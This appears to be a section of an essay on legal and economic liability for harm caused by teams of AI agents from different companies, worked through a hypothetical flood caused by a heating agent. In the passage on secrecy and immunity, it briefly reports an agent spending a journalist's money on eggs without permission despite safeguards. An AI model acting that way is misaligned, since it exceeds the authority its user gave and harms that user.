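Suppose a court requires all three precautions and can tell who took them. If A and B take theirs and C does not, the chance of a flood is 10% and C alone is liable. If C can pay the damages, it expects to lose 10,000 by skipping a precaution that costs 2,000, so it takes the precaution. The same is true of A and B.

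Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that this works however the court divides the damages among careless companies. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, restates the proof for two companies, and the idea extends to three. If all three were careless, they would expect to pay 20,000 in total. However the court divided that sum, at least one company would owe more than 2,000 and would do better to take care. The two still careless would then expect to pay 15,000 in total, so one of them would also switch. The last would expect to pay the whole 10,000, so it would take care too.

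The argument holds only if a company pays the whole loss when it alone is careless. Kornhauser and Revesz point out that several liability does not always meet this condition. If a court charged A only 20% when B and C had been careful, A would expect to pay 2,000, the same as the cost of its precaution. A court that divides damages by fault should avoid this mistake, because it would assign no share to the careful companies.

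C's lack of money is still a problem. With 10,000 to lose, C expects to pay only 1,000 if it is careless, so it skips the frost check. Shavell found that this problem is generally milder under negligence, as it is here. C would run the check if it had more than 20,000 to lose, compared with 40,000 under strict liability. The threshold is lower because under negligence the check would free C from liability altogether, instead of only making a flood less likely.

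A and B still take care, so the chance of a flood is 10%, as low as in the best row of the table. But Ben does much worse. Only C is liable, so he receives 10,000. Joint liability does not help him, because A and B were careful and owe nothing. If all three companies had been careful and the pipes had burst anyway, he would receive nothing.

Courts also make mistakes, and victims often lack evidence. If Ben could prove A's carelessness only one time in six, A would expect to pay about 1,700 for being careless and would skip its precaution. Golding found that when companies know more than the court about how careful they were, letting them claim contribution from each other can lead to better care than leaving the loss with whichever one the victim sues. A knows more than a court about how often its agent drops limits.

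Jurors may also blame the wrong person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, warns of "blame leakage" from an AI system to its user. If a jury moved ten percentage points of fault from B to Ana under several liability, B would owe 10,000 less and Ben would have to collect that money from Ana, a householder. For this reason, the study recommends joint and several liability among careless deployers and users of generative AI, even if that slows deployment.

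Joint liability would also change how the companies negotiate. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally blameworthy defendants, where the victim has an independent 50% chance of winning against each. The victim can expect $50 under several liability and $75 under joint liability, because under joint liability winning against either defendant recovers the full amount. That makes carelessness more expensive but victims less willing to settle. The effect on settlement can reverse when both claims depend on the same finding. Ben's claims against A and C are closer to the independent case because they depend on different facts, a dropped limit and a missing check.

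### Making A pay for everything

If A alone is strictly liable, its own precaution saves it 5,000. A also gains 5,000 from each precaution that B or C takes, so it could pay each of them 2,000 to take care and still be 3,000 better off each time.

This requires A to see whether B and C did what it paid for. B's precaution is easy to check, because A's agent can see whether a forecast comes with its assumptions. C's frost check is inside software that A cannot inspect, so A would have to test it. If A can check neither company, it takes only its own precaution and expects to spend 17,000 a year (15,000 in damages and 2,000 on the precaution). If it can check both, it expects to spend 11,000. A should therefore be willing to spend up to 6,000 a year on checking them.

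Shavell makes a similar case for extending liability from the party that does harm to a second party connected to it. This reduces risk to the extent that the second party has money at stake and can control the first. A has only partial control over C's agent, since it can choose, test and instruct the agent but cannot rewrite it.

The first condition matters at least as much, because if A has less than 40,000, it does not take its own precaution and has no reason to pay anyone else to take theirs. The chance of a flood goes back to 20%, and Ben can collect only what A has. A legislature that made the coordinating company solely liable would therefore have to make sure the company could pay.

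### The company that trained the model

The rules also affect whoever trained the model inside C's agent. In an August analysis by Axios, Anat Lior argued that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. In two recent economic models, rules at one level affect spending at another.

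*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but don't directly cost the provider anything, so the provider gains from a safer model only because it can charge more for it.

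Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may spend too little. The provider's safety work benefits every firm, but the provider captures only part of that benefit in bargaining. The firms would sometimes gain by jointly paying for a safer model, but each one bargains alone. The provider also spends more on safety when firms pay a fixed subscription than when they pay by the token.

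*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety rule can make products less safe if it applies only to the firms that adapt a model. Suppose that, without any rule, the model's maker would contribute six units of safety and the adapting firm four, for a total of ten. If a rule requires the adapting firm's finished product to reach nine, the maker can contribute nothing and leave that firm to supply all nine, so the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. The paper also finds that suitable standards for both companies avoid this, and can leave both better off because each can count on the other's effort.

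Tsoy's model does not produce this backfiring, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. It is hard to say which model is closer to the real market, and neither describes an open search, because the companies in both models bargain before they start work. But the mechanism could easily appear in Ana's team. If the law required a frost check in every heating agent but required nothing of coordinating agents, A could stop worrying about dropped limits.

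Both models also leave out much of what matters to Ben. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to people.

### When one precaution would have been enough

In the numbers so far, each precaution helps by the same amount regardless of the others. But in Ben's flood, either A's precaution or C's alone would probably have been enough.

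Suppose any one precaution cut the chance of a flood from 20% to 1%. Paying for all three would then be wasteful. A company with more than about 10,500 to lose would take its precaution if it expected the others to do nothing (C, with 10,000 to lose, falls just short), but each would prefer to let another company pay. Companies that have agreed on a division of work can decide who takes the precaution, but strangers whose agents have just met may each assume that someone else has dealt with frost, roughly as A and C did.

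A court in a negligence case would then have to decide who should have taken the precaution. If courts consistently gave the same answer, such as that whoever controls a heating system must check for frost, companies could plan accordingly.

### Fewer logs and fewer updates

A careless company may save money by not keeping logs. If missing logs are the reason Ben can prove his case only one time in six, not keeping them saves A more than 8,000 a year in expected damages.

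*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this behaviour in cyber insurance. Companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and they bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues see no reason to expect AI to be different.

But a careful company wants logs because it can use them to prove that it was careful. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggests that English judges may draw inferences, or treat a claimant's evidence more generously, when the defendant's failure to keep records has contributed to the uncertainty. If judges did this reliably, a missing log would hurt a defendant about as much as a damaging one.

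Under strict liability, if A alone has to pay Ben, it gains little by hiding its own carelessness from him. Records of what B's and C's agents did could help A recover money from B and C. Those records might also reveal A's mistake, so A would want to keep the messages it received more than the ones it sent.

The Taskforce also thinks a developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already released updates to deal with risks. That could discourage C from adding a frost check after a near miss. A&O Shearman notes this perverse incentive but expects developers to have stronger reasons to update, because not doing so makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach of duty. That seems right for a company with money, but one that could not pay a judgment has less reason to worry about causing harm or breaching a duty.

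### Poor companies, closed lists and mergers

A company can also gain by having little money. Under several strict liability, a solvent C takes care and expects to spend 9,500 a year, which covers its 2,000 precaution and a 15% chance of paying 50,000. If C has only 10,000, it skips the precaution and expects to pay 2,000 a year. It can use the 7,500 difference to undercut a more responsible rival.

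Large firms in other industries have deliberately limited their liability by buying hazardous inputs from small companies with few assets, or by setting up subsidiaries to hold the risk. A wealthy developer could likewise let a thinly funded operator run its heating agent. This would protect the developer from liability for the way the operator ran the agent, though the developer might still be liable for its own careless design.

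Open search helps such companies find customers, because registries rank agents by relevance, not by whether the company behind them could pay for flood damage. Whether A's agent avoids these companies depends on the rule. If A does not answer for C's mistakes, A has little reason to pay more for a careful heating agent, apart from its duty to choose sensibly. If A answers for everything, it would pay up to 5,000 a year more for an agent with a frost check.

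A could also stop searching openly and choose from a closed list. It could then test ten heating agents thoroughly instead of dealing with a new one each time. Products such as Google's Agent Registry already offer this option. When A alone is liable, being able to check B and C is worth up to 6,000 a year to it, so open search would be worth keeping only if it found better or cheaper agents that were worth more than that to A.

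Or A could buy B and C. One company that owned all three agents would bear the whole 100,000, so it would take every precaution worth taking, and its engineers could test the agents together. Current law discourages the purchase in one respect, because A would answer for a heating agent it built and ran itself but generally not for a contractor's. A rule that made A answer for the whole team would remove that reason to hire contractors.

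Small developers would lose business under both closed lists and mergers. A new heating agent with an excellent frost check might never get onto A's list, because A pays the same to test an agent that does ten jobs as one that does ten thousand.

### What contracts can change

If every company could pay and bargaining cost nothing, it would matter less which of them the law held liable first. A could accept liability to Ben and make C promise to repay 50,000 if the frost check was missing. C would then have a reason to add the check.

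C's promise is worth at most 10,000 if that is all C has. In an open search, A's agent either accepts C's standard terms, which might limit C's liability to the price of the job, or looks for another heating agent.

A&O Shearman describes companies in A's position as the "squeezed middle". A may disclaim liability in its terms with customers, but if it owes a customer more than it can recover from its suppliers, it bears the difference. Suppose A owes Ana 100,000 for her misdirected payment, B's and C's terms cap their liability at 50 each, and the company that trained A's model accepts no liability. A pays at least 99,900 of the loss. This usefully gives A a strong reason to be careful, but it leaves B and C with almost none.

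A can respond by having its agent read the terms before hiring anyone and reject any heating company that excludes liability for property damage. If every coordinating agent did this, companies like C would have to offer better terms to get work.

These contracts only determine who ends up paying after Ben has collected.

### Who will insure a team of strangers?

Insurance could make up for C's lack of money, but C has little reason to buy it because most of the premium would cover losses that C could never pay anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that the law must require insurance, and cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that companies behave as the theory predicts when they cannot pay.

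Suppose the law made C insure its 50,000 share of the loss, and insurers charged exactly what they expected to pay out. If nobody else took care, C's premium would be 10,000 without a frost check and 7,500 with one. The 2,500 saving exceeds the cost of the check, so C would add it. But if the insurer could not tell whether C had a check, adding one would not lower the premium. In that case, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful than they would be with their own assets at risk.

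Insurers can, in principle, test software. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether an agent works alone or in a team, and corrupting one agent's output to see whether the failure spreads. An insurer could send C's agent a forecast and an instruction with no frost limit. C would have to repeat the test after every significant update, because a result from March is weak evidence about the agent that runs in December.

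A simpler rule would require C to hold a minimum amount of money. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) points out that both asset minimums and compulsory insurance can shut out companies that ought to be in business. A minimum of 50,000 would exclude C even if it could easily afford a premium of 7,500. Compulsory insurance is less likely to exclude such companies, but a hobbyist who gives a heating agent away could afford neither the minimum nor the premium.

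Insurers are moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Trout and colleagues report that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, filed wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover, which would normally pay for a neighbour's flooded flat. The wording took effect in January 2026. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

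The standard wording defines generative AI as a system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". All three agents in Ana's team could fall within this definition if they are built on language models. Trout and colleagues think it is workable for an exclusion, but they point out that it doesn't distinguish a program that only writes text from an agent that acts.

Some insurers now sell separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. That is more than enough for Ben's flood, but the policies are expensive, hard to find and often narrow in what they cover. Two gaps matter particularly for a team that forms during a task.

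The first is the model. Three providers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses that begin with a failure in an outside company's model. If C's agent turned off the heating because its model invented a fact about frost, C's policy might not pay. C and its insurer could then argue for years over whether the fault lay in the model or in how C had set it up. Trout and colleagues say it is often impossible to tell without good technical logs.

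The other gap is harm that emerges from several agents influencing each other. Trout and colleagues leave open how policies should handle it. Until insurers settle this, A cannot be sure that a heating agent's insurance covers its work with A's own agent.

Exclusions still affect behaviour somewhat. If A's policy no longer covers open search, A has to bear the risk itself, buy separate cover or switch open search off. For a cautious company, switching it off is easiest.

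### Is it bad if liability discourages open search?

Supporters of liability say companies prevent harm when they have to pay for it. Ryan Calo told Axios that even negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The environmental studies also suggest that liability prevents harm, but nobody has yet measured how it affects developers of AI agents.

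Critics reply that it will also discourage useful products. According to Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders in one survey had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. The figure is limited support for the critics' claim, because a business might fear damage to its own operations more than a lawsuit. Many of the report's authors also work for insurers or brokers, which have an interest in showing unmet demand. Tsoy's model supports the critics on one point, that very strict safety requirements can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the AI model's provider out of the market.

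Fear of lawsuits may also make developers secretive, according to Haykel (2025) in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. One policy Haykel considers would give companies immunity from liability if they accepted outside audits and disclosed how their systems work. Companies protected from lawsuits should be more willing to report failures. Haykel also points out that agents can cause harm even when nobody has been grossly careless. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent such purchases.

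With full immunity, however, A, B and C would save nothing by taking care, so safety would depend entirely on the audit. An auditor who tested each agent alone could easily miss the dropped frost limit. Trout and colleagues also warn against blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. They prefer compulsory disclosure and easier anonymous reporting, which would encourage openness without giving up damages.

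Discouraging open search can be the right result. Suppose open search is worth 9,000 a year more to A and its customers than the next best way of heating a flat cheaply. With all three precautions, the team costs 6,000 to run safely and still causes an expected 5,000 of damage to neighbours. The total of 11,000 is more than the benefit, so open search is not worth using for this job. Under negligence, the companies would use it anyway, because careful companies do not pay for the remaining floods. Under strict liability, a solvent A that had to pay for everything would stop using it.

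The objection is stronger when open search benefits people whose interests A does not count. A new developer might find its first customers that way, and competition between heating agents might lower prices for people who never use A. A company that bears all the risk but gets only part of the benefit will close its list too soon. A government could subsidise tests or insurance for small developers, so that Ben would not have to bear the cost of helping them.

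Liability should also have much less effect on harmless tasks. An agent that suggests names for a cat can do very little damage, so A could keep hiring strangers for that under any of these rules.
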